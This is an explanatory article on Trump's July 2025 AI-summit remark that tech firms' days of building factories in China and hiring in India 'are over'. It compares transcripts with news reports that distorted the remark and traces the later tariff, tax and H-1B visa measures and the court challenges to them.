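# Trump's July 2025 remark that tech firms' days of building factories in China and hiring in India "are over"

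## What did Trump say, and how did reports change it?

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told a Washington audience of technology executives, investors and officials that much of the technology industry had pursued a "radical globalism". He complained that the country's largest technology companies had built factories in China and hired workers in India. He also criticized their handling of profits in Ireland, though transcripts and newspapers disagree about the verb he used. "Under President Trump those days are over," he said. The remark took up about a minute of a long speech on artificial intelligence (AI). By the next day, several news sites, most of them Indian, had turned it into an order to Google and Microsoft to stop hiring from India.

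Trump made the remark at a summit called "Winning the AI Race". He began speaking at 5:21 p.m. in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, according to the Office of the Federal Register's catalogue entry for the speech, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). The hosts were All-In, an American podcast on technology and business, according to the Irish news site The Journal, and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of American legislators and tech investors, according to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of the podcast's hosts, was also Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had spent six months producing the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, which was published the day of the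 summit.

Goldman estimated the audience at several hundred, and Vice President JD Vance spoke to it before Trump arrived. Trump greeted Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its rival AMD and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The Office of the Federal Register lists everyone he named, and none of them are from Google, Microsoft, Meta or Apple, though people from those companies may still have been in the room.

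### The passage

Trump raised the subject about halfway through his speech. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), a transcript timestamped about every half-minute, places the passage between 26:42 and 27:59. The passage is about 140 words long, out of roughly 9,000 that the transcript attributes to Trump over a little more than 54 minutes.

Trump had been listing what the AI race would require of the country, such as clearing away obsolete systems and cutting regulation. "Perhaps most importantly", he said, it would require "a new spirit of patriotism and national loyalty" in Silicon Valley and "long beyond" it. He cited the factories and the hiring as evidence that this loyalty was lacking.

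Trump then accused much of the industry of having long followed a "radical globalism", which he said had made millions of Americans feel "distrustful and betrayed". He added that everybody in the room knew it.

Trump said many of the largest companies had benefited from American freedom. Meanwhile, he said, they were "building their factories in China, hiring workers in India" and, in Roll Call's transcript, "slashing profits in Ireland". He also accused them of "dismissing and even censoring their fellow citizens right here at home". He did not elaborate on these last two accusations, which have nothing to do with where a company puts its work. "Censoring" presumably refers to how social media companies moderate what people post. "Dismissing" is less clear. It could mean laying Americans off, given the mention of hiring in India, but alongside "censoring" it more naturally means treating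 them with contempt.

"Under President Trump those days are over" directly follows this list, so "those days" refers to everything on it, including censorship. Trump gave no date or penalty.

Trump then said American technology companies should be "all in for America." He told them, "We want you to put America first. You have to do that," and said twice, "That's all we ask." It is a little odd to present this as both an obligation and a modest request, and Trump didn't say what either would mean for a company with engineers in Hyderabad. It might have to close the office, stop adding to it, or just invest more at home. He went straight on to introduce the AI Action Plan.

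The July passage names no company, product or penalty, though Trump could be far more specific when he wanted a particular company to act. In May 2025, as The Wire recalled in its report on the summit, he posted that he expected iPhones sold in the United States to be made there, "not India, or anyplace else", and that Apple would otherwise pay a tariff of at least 25%.

### The rest of the speech

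Most of the speech was friendlier to tech companies than the passage suggests. In Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, a second full transcript, Trump looks around the room early on and says he sees no "losers". Some ten minutes before the passage, he credits the technology to the "incredible genius" of Silicon Valley, "the most brilliant place anywhere on earth". Shortly after that, he speaks warmly of China, where he accuses the companies of building their factories: "Have a lot of respect for President Xi. We have a great relationship."

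He also promised the companies very fast federal permits and said they could build their own power plants and sell the surplus electricity to the grid. A new tax law would let them write off the full cost of factories, equipment and buildings at once. He wanted one federal rule for AI instead of fifty state ones, and he thought it unworkable to make AI developers pay for every book and article their systems learn from.

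About ten minutes after the passage, Trump named some of the large companies he had not identified in it. He said Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were investing $320 billion or more that year in data centres and other AI infrastructure. He called the people who ran them "very smart people, very good people", and admitted that he had not liked them much in his first term but had since changed his mind. Near the end of the speech he praised Google and Meta again, along with OpenAI. If putting America first has a concrete meaning in the speech, it is probably spending money in the United States, which a company could do while still hiring in India.

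Trump gave no blunt instruction in the closing minutes either. He returned to the slogan ("We must put America first") and predicted a golden age "built by American workers". Then he signed three executive orders, which are written presidential instructions to federal agencies, on data centre permits, AI exports and political bias in the AI that the government buys. In the only other passage about whom technology companies hire, he complained that the Biden administration's subsidies for chip factories had forced companies to take on "woke people". In the same passage he explained why chipmakers were coming to America: "They don't want to pay tariffs so they come and they build here." That was the closest he came to describing how to bring work home, but tariffs apply to goods, so they affect a factory in China and hardly affect a software team in India.

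Trump did not tell any company in the speech to stop hiring in India or building factories in China. He mentioned India once and did not mention visas. Less than two minutes before the passage, he had picked out three people in the audience who were not Americans and asked everyone to "treat them nicely". The Office of the Federal Register indexes the speech under about forty subjects, including coal, transgender athletes and trade with Indonesia, but India and Ireland are not among them.

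### What the reports printed

Within hours, the news agency PTI published an accurate report, *Those days are over* (Singh, 2025). It quoted the passage almost word for word, named no company and described Trump as having "criticised" the firms. Its only real change was to move the passage's opening sentence, about patriotism, after the accusations.

Other outlets turned the criticism into a request and named the companies it was addressed to. The Wire wrote that Trump "has asked Big Tech companies like Google and Microsoft, to stop hiring overseas". DNA India reported that he had sent both companies a strong message to the same effect. The Tribune's *US Prez Trump asks tech giants to stop building factories*, a report from the agency ANI, added Meta. The same report later quotes Trump on the $320 billion, so it presents Google, Meta and Microsoft first as companies at fault and then as model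 investors.

The Wire, DNA India and Outlook Business' *Trump's "No More India Hiring" Ultimatum* all credit the news outlet India Today, so they are much closer to one source than to three independent ones.

Reporters could reasonably paraphrase Trump as wanting less hiring in India. He listed it among the tech industry's faults, declared those days over and added "You have to do that", so he plainly did want less of it. But reporters had no such justification for naming companies, since Trump named none in the passage, or for putting quotation marks around words he did not say, as several outlets did.

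ANI put "stop building factories" in quotation marks. The transcript has "building their factories" but not "stop", the word that makes the phrase a command. Outlook Business combined two sentences into one quotation, "the days of…hiring workers in India are over", although "the days of" is in neither sentence. The body of the article marks the gap with an ellipsis, but the summary under the headline omits it, so the line reads as continuous speech.

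Trump's phrase "radical globalism" changed in stages as news outlets reported it. DNA India, following India Today, put "globalist mindset" in quotation marks, along with a claim that Americans were left "feeling ignored", which is much milder than Trump's "distrustful and betrayed". Kerala Kaumudi's *No more hiring from India, those days are over* (2025) turns the phrase into a full sentence of the speech: "This is the global mindset of the tech industry." The rest of its quotation is also loose, with companies "making profits in Ireland" and "firing and censoring citizens at home". Kerala Kaumudi is a Malayalam newspaper, so the text may have been translated into Malayalam and back into English. That would explain the wording, including "firing" for the ambiguous "dismissing", but not the headline, which puts "No more hiring from India" inside the same quotation marks as Trump's actual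 words, "those days are over".

The worst case is from OpenVoiceNews, a small American site. *Trump Pushes US Tech to Prioritize Domestic Jobs and Innovation* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that tech giants "chased cheap labor and foreign profits" and left American workers "high and dry". It also quotes him as saying "That ends now" and, later, "Build here, hire here, and invest in the American people." None of these quotations appears in the Rev transcript, which covers the speech through to the signing of the orders. They read like a paraphrase that someone put into the first person. The real speech has no instruction as plain as "Build here, hire here", so anyone who relies on this version will think Trump's demand was far more definite than it was.

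American outlets led with other topics. Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* focused on his dislike of the word "artificial". San José Spotlight (2025) quoted the demand to put America first, but concluded from the whole speech that Trump wanted to give tech executives "a lot of leeway". A reader in Delhi would have formed nearly the opposite impression, but the full text better supports San José Spotlight's summary.

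### Hiring in India and hiring from India

Trump spoke of "hiring workers in India", but Kerala Kaumudi printed "hiring workers from India" and The Tribune used "hiring from India" in its headline. The two phrases describe different workers, who are subject to different rules.

Hiring in India is offshoring, which means moving work or production to another country, whether to a company's own staff there or to a supplier. An engineer who lives and works in Bengaluru, for example, earns an Indian salary and doesn't need an American visa. Many multinationals offshore through global capability centres, offices where they employ their own people for engineering, finance or support. Microsoft, Google, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley all run large ones in India, according to Fortune (2025).

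Hiring from India usually means bringing the worker to the United States, commonly on an H-1B, a temporary work visa for skilled foreigners. The American government has direct control over this kind of hiring because it decides who gets the visa and on what terms, but it has no comparable control over hiring for a job in Bengaluru.

Several reports turned a remark about hiring in India into one about hiring Indians. American Kahani said Trump had urged companies "to cease hiring Indian workers" and called the speech an escalation of his immigration restrictions. Gulte's headline, *Stop Hiring Indians, Trump Tells Microsoft, Google*, went further by making nationality the issue. It would
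 apply to an Indian citizen working in Seattle but not to an American working in Hyderabad, whereas the wording of the speech suggests, if anything, the reverse. Outlook Business followed the quotation with figures about Indians in the United States, not workers in India. It reported that Indians received 72.3% of H-1B visas in fiscal 2023 and that nearly 98,000 Indian students were in a programme that lets foreign graduates of American universities work temporarily.

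The confusion is understandable because the administration had just disclosed its plan to replace the H-1B lottery with a weighted selection, as The Wire noted in the same article, so visas were on Indian readers' minds. But it can lead to a serious mistake about policy, because restricting H-1B hiring may increase hiring in India. When the administration raised the H-1B fee that September, Fortune reported that the new rules could push American companies to expand their centres in India. A reader who thought the July speech was about visas would see the fee as Trump keeping his word, even though it might increase the hiring in India that he had said was over.

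### "Slashing" or "stashing"

One word of the passage remains in doubt. Roll Call, Rev and the PTI report quote Trump as saying the companies were "slashing profits in Ireland", while Outlook Business and DNA India have "stashing". The Wire printed the sentence twice in one article, once with each verb.

"Stashing" makes much better sense than "slashing", which would mean cutting profits. The usual charge against American companies is that they book profits in Ireland that they made elsewhere, to lower their tax. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Corporate Tax Base That Now Resides in Ireland*, Ireland taxes large firms at 15%, compared with 21% in the United States, and gives generous deductions for buying intellectual property from another part of the same group. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called Ireland his "favourite tax scam" in an interview on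 All-In, as The Journal reported, and the Irish enterprise minister, Peter Burke, rejected the description.

The transcripts nonetheless have "slashing", and they do not look like copies of one another. Roll Call has countries paying a tariff "on autos", while Rev has "on orders". A third, Speak AI's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, which software made from the podcast's recording, also has "slashing", though it is full of its own errors, such as "Ai" for Ireland in "slashing profits in Ai". So Trump most likely said "slashing", or something that sounded like it, and meant "stashing". The newspapers that printed "stashing" may have corrected him without saying so, or heard what they expected to hear.

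The official text to cite is document DCPD-202500787 in the Compilation of Presidential Documents, which comes from a transcript that the White House communications office released on July 24. Official transcribers can correct slips of the tongue, so the recording is the only source for exactly what Trump said aloud.

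## How did the administration, the companies and India react?

Three days later, David Sacks, the White House adviser whose podcast co-hosted the summit, wrote in a recap of the week on X that Trump had some "hard talk" for Silicon Valley companies "who had pushed outsourcing and offshoring as relentlessly as any industry" (Sacks, 2025). He quoted the passage but replaced its sentence about China, India and Ireland with an ellipsis, so "those days are over" directly follows "radical globalism" and his readers didn't learn which countries Trump had complained about. He probably didn't cut the sentence to save space, since another post in the thread is about twice as long. Sacks announced no measure to back up the talk, and his account is labelled "Personal views only".

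### Vance and Microsoft

Vice President JD Vance had made a related complaint on the same stage earlier in the day. According to the software-made transcript of All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race*, a host asked him who would be responsible if machines displaced workers. Vance was fairly relaxed about automation and pointed out that the United States has more bank tellers now than before the cash machine. He was more worried that large technology firms said they were desperate for workers and needed visas to find them, while fewer American science and engineering graduates seemed to be getting jobs. He said some companies cut 9,000 jobs and then applied for "a bunch of overseas visas", and he called it a "bullshit story" when a company fired 9,000 Americans and then said it could find no workers in America.

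Vance did not name a company until the host asked what Microsoft had said to him about it. He replied that he had not yet talked to Microsoft, but that it was the company in an article someone had sent him a couple of weeks before. Benzinga's *JD Vance Slams Microsoft For Firing Americans, Relying on H-1B Workers* (2025) gives the same account.

Vance's complaint conflicts with Trump's. Microsoft could satisfy Vance by applying for fewer visas and giving the work to its staff in Hyderabad, which is what Trump objected to. Vance was also wrong to speak of 9,000 American workers. CFO Dive reported that the layoffs were spread across Microsoft's global workforce, and the company has not said how many of those laid off were Americans.

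Microsoft told CFO Dive that its visa applications were "in no way related" to the layoffs, partly because some of the laid-off employees held H-1B visas. It added that 78% of the petitions it had filed in the past year were extensions for existing employees. Microsoft's David Cuddy had given the same figure to Blaze News, a conservative site, before Vance spoke.

The available figures mostly support Microsoft, although the company and its critics were counting different things. Before an employer can petition for an H-1B worker, it must file a labour condition application with the Department of Labor, and one application can cover several jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft applied to fill thousands of foreign worker positions*, published a couple of weeks before the summit, found that Microsoft had filed 4,776 applications between September and March, covering 14,181 positions, about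 9,700 of them for new hires. But companies routinely ask for more positions than they intend to fill, so the filings are a poor guide to how many people they bring in.

The number of petitions the government approved is a better guide, and it was much smaller. Washington Examiner counted 2,862 approvals for Microsoft so far that fiscal year: 1,715 modifications such as a changed job title, 399 transfers, 330 renewals, 234 amendments and 184 new hires, who made up about 6% of the total. If the transfers were people joining from other employers, newcomers made up about 20%, which fits Microsoft's 78% fairly well. The CFO's *Microsoft faces backlash over 9,000 layoffs due to H-1B visa issue* (2025) put new petitions in 2024 at about 1,200, or a tenth of the company's new hiring.

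Microsoft did not fire 9,000 people and bring in 14,000 foreigners, despite what a quick reading of the filings suggested. But its answer addresses only part of Vance's complaint. A visa extension keeps a foreign worker in a job that a laid-off American might have been able to do, and Microsoft did not explain how it chose whom to keep.

The day after the summit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent employees a memo about the layoffs, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*. Nadella (2025) wrote that the job cuts had been "weighing heavily" on him and that overall headcount was "relatively unchanged". He mentioned neither Vance nor visas, so the memo is hard to read as a response to Vance, which is how Nigam (2025) presented it in *Microsoft layoff 9000 people due to H-1B visa issue*. GeekWire (2025) described a more likely reason, growing unease among Microsoft's staff after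 more than 15,000 layoffs that year. A steady worldwide headcount doesn't settle the argument about offshoring, because the total would be the same if jobs had moved from Seattle to Hyderabad.

Critics repeated the charge a year later. When Microsoft announced 4,800 more layoffs in July 2026, Fox News' *Fury erupts as US brand fires 1,600 employees* (2026) compared them with 2,273 H-1B approvals that year. As in 2025, the approval total alone does not show how many of those workers were new to the company.

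### The other companies

The technology industry praised the AI Action Plan but did not address Trump's accusation. On July 24 the White House published a long list of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It includes Amazon, Meta, IBM, Salesforce and Anthropic, and trade bodies such as TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council. None of the endorsements mentions offshoring, India or Ireland, and those that mention China describe it as a competitor in AI. Google, Microsoft and Apple are not listed under their own names.

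The closest thing to a reply came from Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said the company was investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in infrastructure across the United States and creating American jobs. His statement addressed the call to "put America first" but did not mention hiring abroad.

The White House compiled its list to show support and was unlikely to include a rebuttal, so the list is weak evidence that nobody objected. *Trump's Amber Caution to Silicon Valley on India Hiring*, by the retired Indian civil servant Karan Bir Singh Sidhu, is slightly better evidence. It said within days of the speech that Google and Microsoft had not commented on it. Sidhu guessed that they were keeping quiet because of "election-year political headwinds", but 2025 had no presidential or midterm election.

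The companies had simpler reasons to say nothing. Trump had not named them in the passage, and the rest of the day had gone well for them. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called the summit a "victory lap" for people who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Her column does not mention the passage. It took up one minute of a speech of more than fifty minutes, and a company that objected to it would have risked losing what Trump promised in the rest.

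### India and Ireland

The Indian government seems not to have answered the remark either. Sidhu reported that the foreign ministry was discussing only the trade negotiations, which the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, described as going "fantastically". Sidhu also found no formal statement from Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry. By the time the foreign ministry's spokesman spoke at a briefing about a week after the speech, Trump had announced a 25% tariff on Indian goods. The Wire reported that the spokesman said India's partnership with the United States had "weathered several transitions and challenges", but he was not talking about hiring.

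The tariff also gave the opposition more to criticize. The Week's *All 'taarif' between him and 'Howdy Modi' has meant little* (2025) quoted a July 30 post in which Jairam Ramesh of the Congress party mocked Prime Minister Narendra Modi's friendship with Trump. *Taarif*, Hindi for praise, is a pun on "tariff." Ramesh accused Modi of keeping quiet about Trump's insults, but his complaint was about trade.

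Indian commentators said more than the politicians did. NewsClick's *Globalisation Sans Justice* urged India to "shed the comfort of diplomacy" and answer Trump. Sidhu thought the remark might be a bargaining move before the August 1 tariff deadline. He warned that American companies could shift some work from their global capability centres in India to Canada or Mexico, which would not help American workers. An August 10 article from the news agency IANS, Lokmat Times' *Trump's call to stop hiring foreign techies could be blessing in disguise* (2025), was more optimistic. It called the remark a "rare opening" for India to stop being the world's back office and build its own technology.

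The American Bazaar, an Indian-American outlet, was more restrained, noting that Trump had introduced no policy aimed at how American technology companies hire Indian professionals.

Investors may have reacted, but the evidence is poor. On July 24 the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten large Indian technology companies, fell 2.21%, while the broader Nifty 50 fell 0.63%, according to Business Standard (2025). Dhanam's *Trump's threat over American IT companies in India hiring Indians rattles markets* attributed the fall to Trump's remark, along with his tariff threats and weak company results. The timing fits, because Trump spoke overnight, Indian time, and the news was out before the Mumbai market opened.

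Two other market reports that day explained the fall without mentioning the remark. Dudeja, in *Sensex drops 500 pts, Nifty below 25,200 as IT stocks drag*, listed disappointing results, selling by foreign investors and the unfinished trade deal with the United States. Upstox's *Infosys, Coforge* (2025) called the fall "a little surprising", since Infosys had reported higher profits, but attributed it to a cautious sales forecast and analysts' doubts about client spending.

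The pattern of losses favours these explanations. Coforge fell 9.39% and Persistent Systems 7.70% just after both had published results, while Infosys was down only a little over 1% at midday. A threat to American hiring in India should have hurt these companies more evenly. The index had also lost 6% in the month to that day's close, most of it before Trump spoke. The remark may have added to the selling, but one day's prices are not enough to tell by how much.

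Ireland appears not to have responded to the accusation about profits. Four days after the speech, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, welcomed a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States and said it would help protect Irish jobs, according to the Department of the Taoiseach's *Taoiseach welcomes outcome to trade talks between European Commission and US* (2025). He had been just as careful in March, when Trump complained that Ireland had taken America's drug companies, as The Journal's *Taoiseach won't be drawn on Trump claim* (2025) reported.

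### Is the accusation fair?

The case for Trump's accusation is that the companies owe something to the country because they grew up under American law, with American customers and investors. It therefore seems unfair for them to send work abroad and leave Americans with the losses. Vance had said in a March 2025 speech that when factories close and jobs go overseas, workers lose their financial security and suffer "a profound loss of personal and communal identity". He also thought the loss of industry endangered national security.

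The evidence is strongest on Ireland. Irish exports of computer services rose from €32 billion in 2015 to €196 billion in 2022, and The Journal explained that global companies were booking their profits there, not that the country was producing that much more. Some Irish experts have conceded the general point. In the Irish Examiner's *Ireland could lose pharma tax to US after Trump accusations, experts warn*, published before the July speech, Aidan Regan, a political economist at University College Dublin, said "Trump is right" about American drug companies. But a company can move profits to Dublin without moving any jobs, so this evidence does not support the argument about hiring.

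On hiring, Trump's supporters mostly pointed to visas. Blaze News' *Trump and Vance go after tech companies for firing Americans* treated his remark and Vance's as one complaint. The American Spectator's *Tech Companies Are Laying Off Americans to Replace Them With H-1B Workers* noted that the tech industry had cut more than 150,000 jobs in 2024 but still used more H-1B visas than any other industry. Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering had some of the highest unemployment rates among young graduates. The article also repeated a claim that Microsoft wanted 14,181 new H-1B hires, which the breakdown of the filings contradicts.

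Opponents of the H-1B visa programme had given the Washington Examiner a better argument before the speech. Ira Mehlman of the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns for lower immigration, said employers have more control over the pay and movement of guest workers than of Americans. John Miano, a lawyer at the Immigration Reform Law Institute, said that replacing Americans with H-1B workers is "explicitly legal". If they are right, a company can prefer foreign workers even when enough Americans are available. That is a serious criticism of the visa rules, but it isn't evidence that Americans lose jobs when companies hire in India.

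Layoffs and foreign hiring can also happen together without one causing the other. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told GeekWire that record capital spending, an estimated $80 billion in a year, had put pressure on the company to cut operating costs, which at technology companies usually means cutting staff. Much of the capital spending goes on data centres, a kind of investment Trump praised in his speech.

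The case against the accusation is that companies go where they can find skills and customers, and that foreign staff can add to the work done at home. A company with an affordable testing team in Bengaluru may launch a product it would otherwise have dropped, and then need more designers and salespeople in Seattle. Sandeep Aujla, finance chief of the American software company Intuit, made a similar argument for work visas, telling CFO Dive that companies need access to talent from around the world.

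Nasscom had made the argument about skills six months before the speech. In Daily Excelsior's *India, Indian talent play key role in US growth*, its vice president, Shivendra Singh, called it a "myth" that H-1B workers are cheap labour or replace Americans. Nasscom responded to a proposed visa fee in Onmanorama's *Nasscom urges United States to weigh H-1B visa benefits* (2026). It said the industry had spent more than $1.1 billion on technical education and training in the United States, and that Indian firms now employed far fewer H-1B workers there because they were hiring more local staff. Nasscom represents the companies that use the visas, so it is not neutral, but outsiders can check its claim about local hiring.

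The argument about customers also has some support. Microsoft's $3 billion investment in India, which critics hold against the company, is for cloud and AI infrastructure there, and much of that presumably serves Indian customers. A data centre serving Indian businesses does not replace one in Virginia, though an engineering team in Hyderabad that writes software for the whole world might well replace one in Seattle. Trump's phrase "hiring workers in India" covers both cases.

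## Did the demand have any legal force, then or later?

The demand had no legal force when Trump made it. Nothing he signed on July 23 restricted hiring in India or building factories in China. He has since acted on visas for people coming to the United States and on tariffs on goods. Those measures affect many of the same companies, but an American company that employs engineers in Bengaluru can still hire more of them without U.S. government approval.

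### What Trump signed that evening

Nextgov's *Trump signs 3 executive orders to advance AI* (2025) outlines the three orders. One speeds up federal permits for data centres and their power supplies. Another directs agencies to avoid buying "woke" AI, which in practice means language models that fail the order's tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

The third order promotes exports. According to *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), a fact sheet from the White House, the Commerce Department will choose packages of American hardware, AI models and applications to sell to allies, and the government can support the sales with loans and guarantees. None of the three orders deals with offshoring or foreign hiring.

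Trump could have used federal purchasing against offshoring, since several of the largest technology companies sell to the government. He had done so in August 2020, though only by ordering agencies to review their contractors' use of offshoring and of temporary foreign workers, according to Fragomen's *President Trump Orders Review of Foreign Hiring by Federal Contractors* (2020). In July 2025 he used federal purchasing against political bias in chatbots.

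The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has no rule against offshoring either. It describes American workers as "central" to policy, but its measures for them address automation. It recommends a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs, tax-free employer payments for AI training, and quick retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. A programmer in Seattle could use that retraining money after losing a job to software, but not after losing it to an office in Hyderabad.

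The plan's proposals on factories are about chips. It says America "must bring semiconductor manufacturing back to U.S. soil", and proposes faster permits and fewer conditions on chip subsidies. It also calls for keeping adversaries' technology out of American data centres, so some Chinese suppliers could lose business. But it sets no penalty for American companies that assemble phones or laptops in China.

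Even a passage against offshoring in the AI Action Plan would not have bound anyone. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes the plan's contents as "nonbinding policy goals". The entry *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government.

### Tariffs on goods

Tariffs are the strongest tool Trump has used against foreign factories, but he started using them before the speech and exempted much of what technology companies import. In April 2025 he excluded smartphones, computers and chips from his new "reciprocal" tariffs. Importers of Chinese-made iPhones therefore avoided the 125% rate on most Chinese goods, but they still paid a separate 20% tariff that Trump had tied to the fentanyl trade.

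On August 6, two weeks after the speech, Trump said he would put a tariff of about 100% on imported chips and exempt companies that were building in the United States. This was the closest he came to a penalty that matched the July demand, because a company could avoid it by doing roughly what he had asked. The tariff he ordered in January 2026 was only 25%, covered a narrow group of advanced chips, and exempted those meant for American data centres.

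India faced a general tariff of 25% from August 7, 2025, and another 25% from August 27. Trump's main justifications were India's trade barriers and its purchases of Russian oil, not American companies' hiring there. In February 2026 he announced a trade deal that would cut the rate to 18%. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs does not authorize tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs on India and China. Trump responded with a global tariff under another law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling did not affect the chip tariff, which rests on a national-security law.

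None of these measures changes the cost of a software team in India, because its work reaches the United States as data, and customs collects no duty on data.

### Taxes on work done abroad

Tax law can affect a company's engineering team in India, and to a small extent it already does. Under the tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025, companies can immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, including software development, but must spread the cost of research done abroad over fifteen years. A company with engineers in both countries therefore has a tax reason to prefer the American ones, although it eventually deducts the full cost of either. Trump signed the law nearly three weeks before the speech, so the law can't be a result of the speech.

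That September, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a much harsher measure, the Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act. It would put a 25% tax on payments that American companies make to foreign persons for work that benefits consumers in the United States, and would bar companies from deducting those payments. A foreign subsidiary is legally a foreign person, so the tax would probably apply to payments to a company's own global capability centre as well as to an Indian supplier.

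The bill is narrower than Trump's phrase "hiring workers in India", because it would tax a Hyderabad team that writes software for Americans but not one that serves Indian customers. Of these measures, only this one directly targets what Trump complained about. But it is one senator's proposal and seems not to have moved beyond the Senate Finance Committee.

### The $100,000 visa fee

The H-1B fee is the measure people most often connect with the July remark. On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation that barred certain H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. Employers had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000 in fees, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

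The fee applied to new petitions, and Reuters reported that it exempted renewals and foreign students already in the country, who receive many of the new H-1B visas. Under official guidance collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, exceptions for other employers were to be "extraordinarily rare" and required, among other things, that no American be available for the job.

Trump's stated reasons were closer to Vance's complaint about visas and layoffs than to his own remark about India. The proclamation, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), cites an unnamed software company that won approval for more than 5,000 H-1B workers in fiscal 2025 while announcing over 15,000 layoffs. The company is almost certainly Microsoft. The example has the same weakness as the earlier criticism of Microsoft, because not every approval is a new hire.

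Twenty states sued over the fee, and the federal judge Leo Sorokin voided it on June 8, 2026, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. Sorokin held that the fee was a tax, which a president cannot impose without authority from Congress. He also found that the administration had skipped the rule-making procedure the law requires, according to IANS's *White House Appeals H-1B $100K Fee Ruling* (2026). The White House saw the payment as a condition of entry. Its spokeswoman, Taylor Rogers, told IANS that Trump had "clear legal authority" to keep out any class of foreigners he judged not to be in America's interest.

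Sorokin's ruling applied nationwide. An appeals court refused on July 24 to suspend it (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). But another judge had already rejected a separate challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, so the courts have not agreed.

Trump extended the H-1B fee on September 18, 2026, days before it would have lapsed. It now runs to September 21, 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The extension did not override the court, so the government still could not collect the fee when Trump signed it, and appeals in both cases were pending.

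### The order on layoffs

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that comes closer to the language of July 2025. In the White House's *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (2026), he complained that many jobs held by H-1B workers "eventually leave the United States entirely". He said that an outsourcing firm places a team of visa holders at an American client, where they replace local staff and work with colleagues in their home country. The firm then moves much of the visa holders' own work abroad "as soon as practicable".

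The order does much less about this than its complaints suggest. Officials who handle H-1B applications must consider whether the employer has laid off similar American workers in the past year or plans to do so, but the order does not tell them to refuse such an employer. The order also gave the Labor Department 30 days to begin reviewing data from past applications for possible violations. The department was already looking for fraud, and its inspector general had issued dozens of subpoenas by July, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration launches H-1B visa fraud investigation* (2026).

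Trump complained about companies moving work abroad, but all of his instructions depend on an employer wanting a visa, so they add a cost only when the worker comes to America. If a company lays off 500 programmers in Oregon and asks for 50 H-1B workers to do some of their work, the order gives officials a reason to question the request. If the company instead hires 500 people in Hyderabad, it files no petition and the order does not apply.

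### How visa limits can send work to India

An employer that cannot bring an engineer to Seattle may hire an American, leave the job unfilled, or employ the engineer abroad. Supporters of the fee are counting on the American getting the job. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, studied how often the work goes abroad in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*

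Glennon combined records of H-1B applications with government survey data on the foreign operations of American multinationals. She then used two changes that individual companies did not control. The first was a cut in the annual visa cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal 2004. To study its effect, she compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with those that had not. The second was the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Because chance decided which applications went forward, a company that lost many of them was probably not very different from one that lost few.

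Both comparisons showed that companies short of visas hired more people abroad, especially in India, China and Canada. Glennon estimated that a multinational added about 0.4 foreign jobs for every visa it failed to get, and that the most international companies added about 0.9.

The fee's supporters could be partly right under the lower figure. If 100 refused visas lead to 40 jobs abroad, Americans may get some of the other 60, although companies may also leave them unfilled. The higher figure is more relevant to Google and Microsoft, which already have large offices in India and can employ a rejected applicant there. Glennon's evidence is nearly twenty years old, but global capability centres have since grown and remote work has become easier, so the effect today could well be larger.

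The evidence since 2025 supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. Reuters reported in September 2026 that visa changes had affected companies' plans and that some of the largest H-1B users, including Google's parent Alphabet, were moving to expand in India. Reuters did not estimate how much of that expansion the changes had caused, and Alphabet has other reasons to grow there.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) cites a reported 92% fall in H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing firms. The drop suggests that the administration's visa policy has changed how these firms behave. But the government had also begun to favour better-paid jobs when selecting applicants, which would hurt the same firms. The figure also covers only visa registrations, so it can't show whether the work went to Americans or stayed in India.

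### Trump on foreign talent

Trump has often argued for letting skilled foreigners in. In June 2024 he said on the All-In podcast that foreign students who graduate from an American college should automatically get a green card, which gives permanent residence. His campaign soon narrowed the promise to the most skilled graduates who passed strict vetting.

Trump has also both criticized and supported the H-1B visa. The Washington Examiner's *Trump protects American workers with H-1B reforms* reports that during the Republican primaries he accused companies of using the visas to replace Americans with lower-paid workers. In December 2024 he said, "I have always been in favor of the visas."

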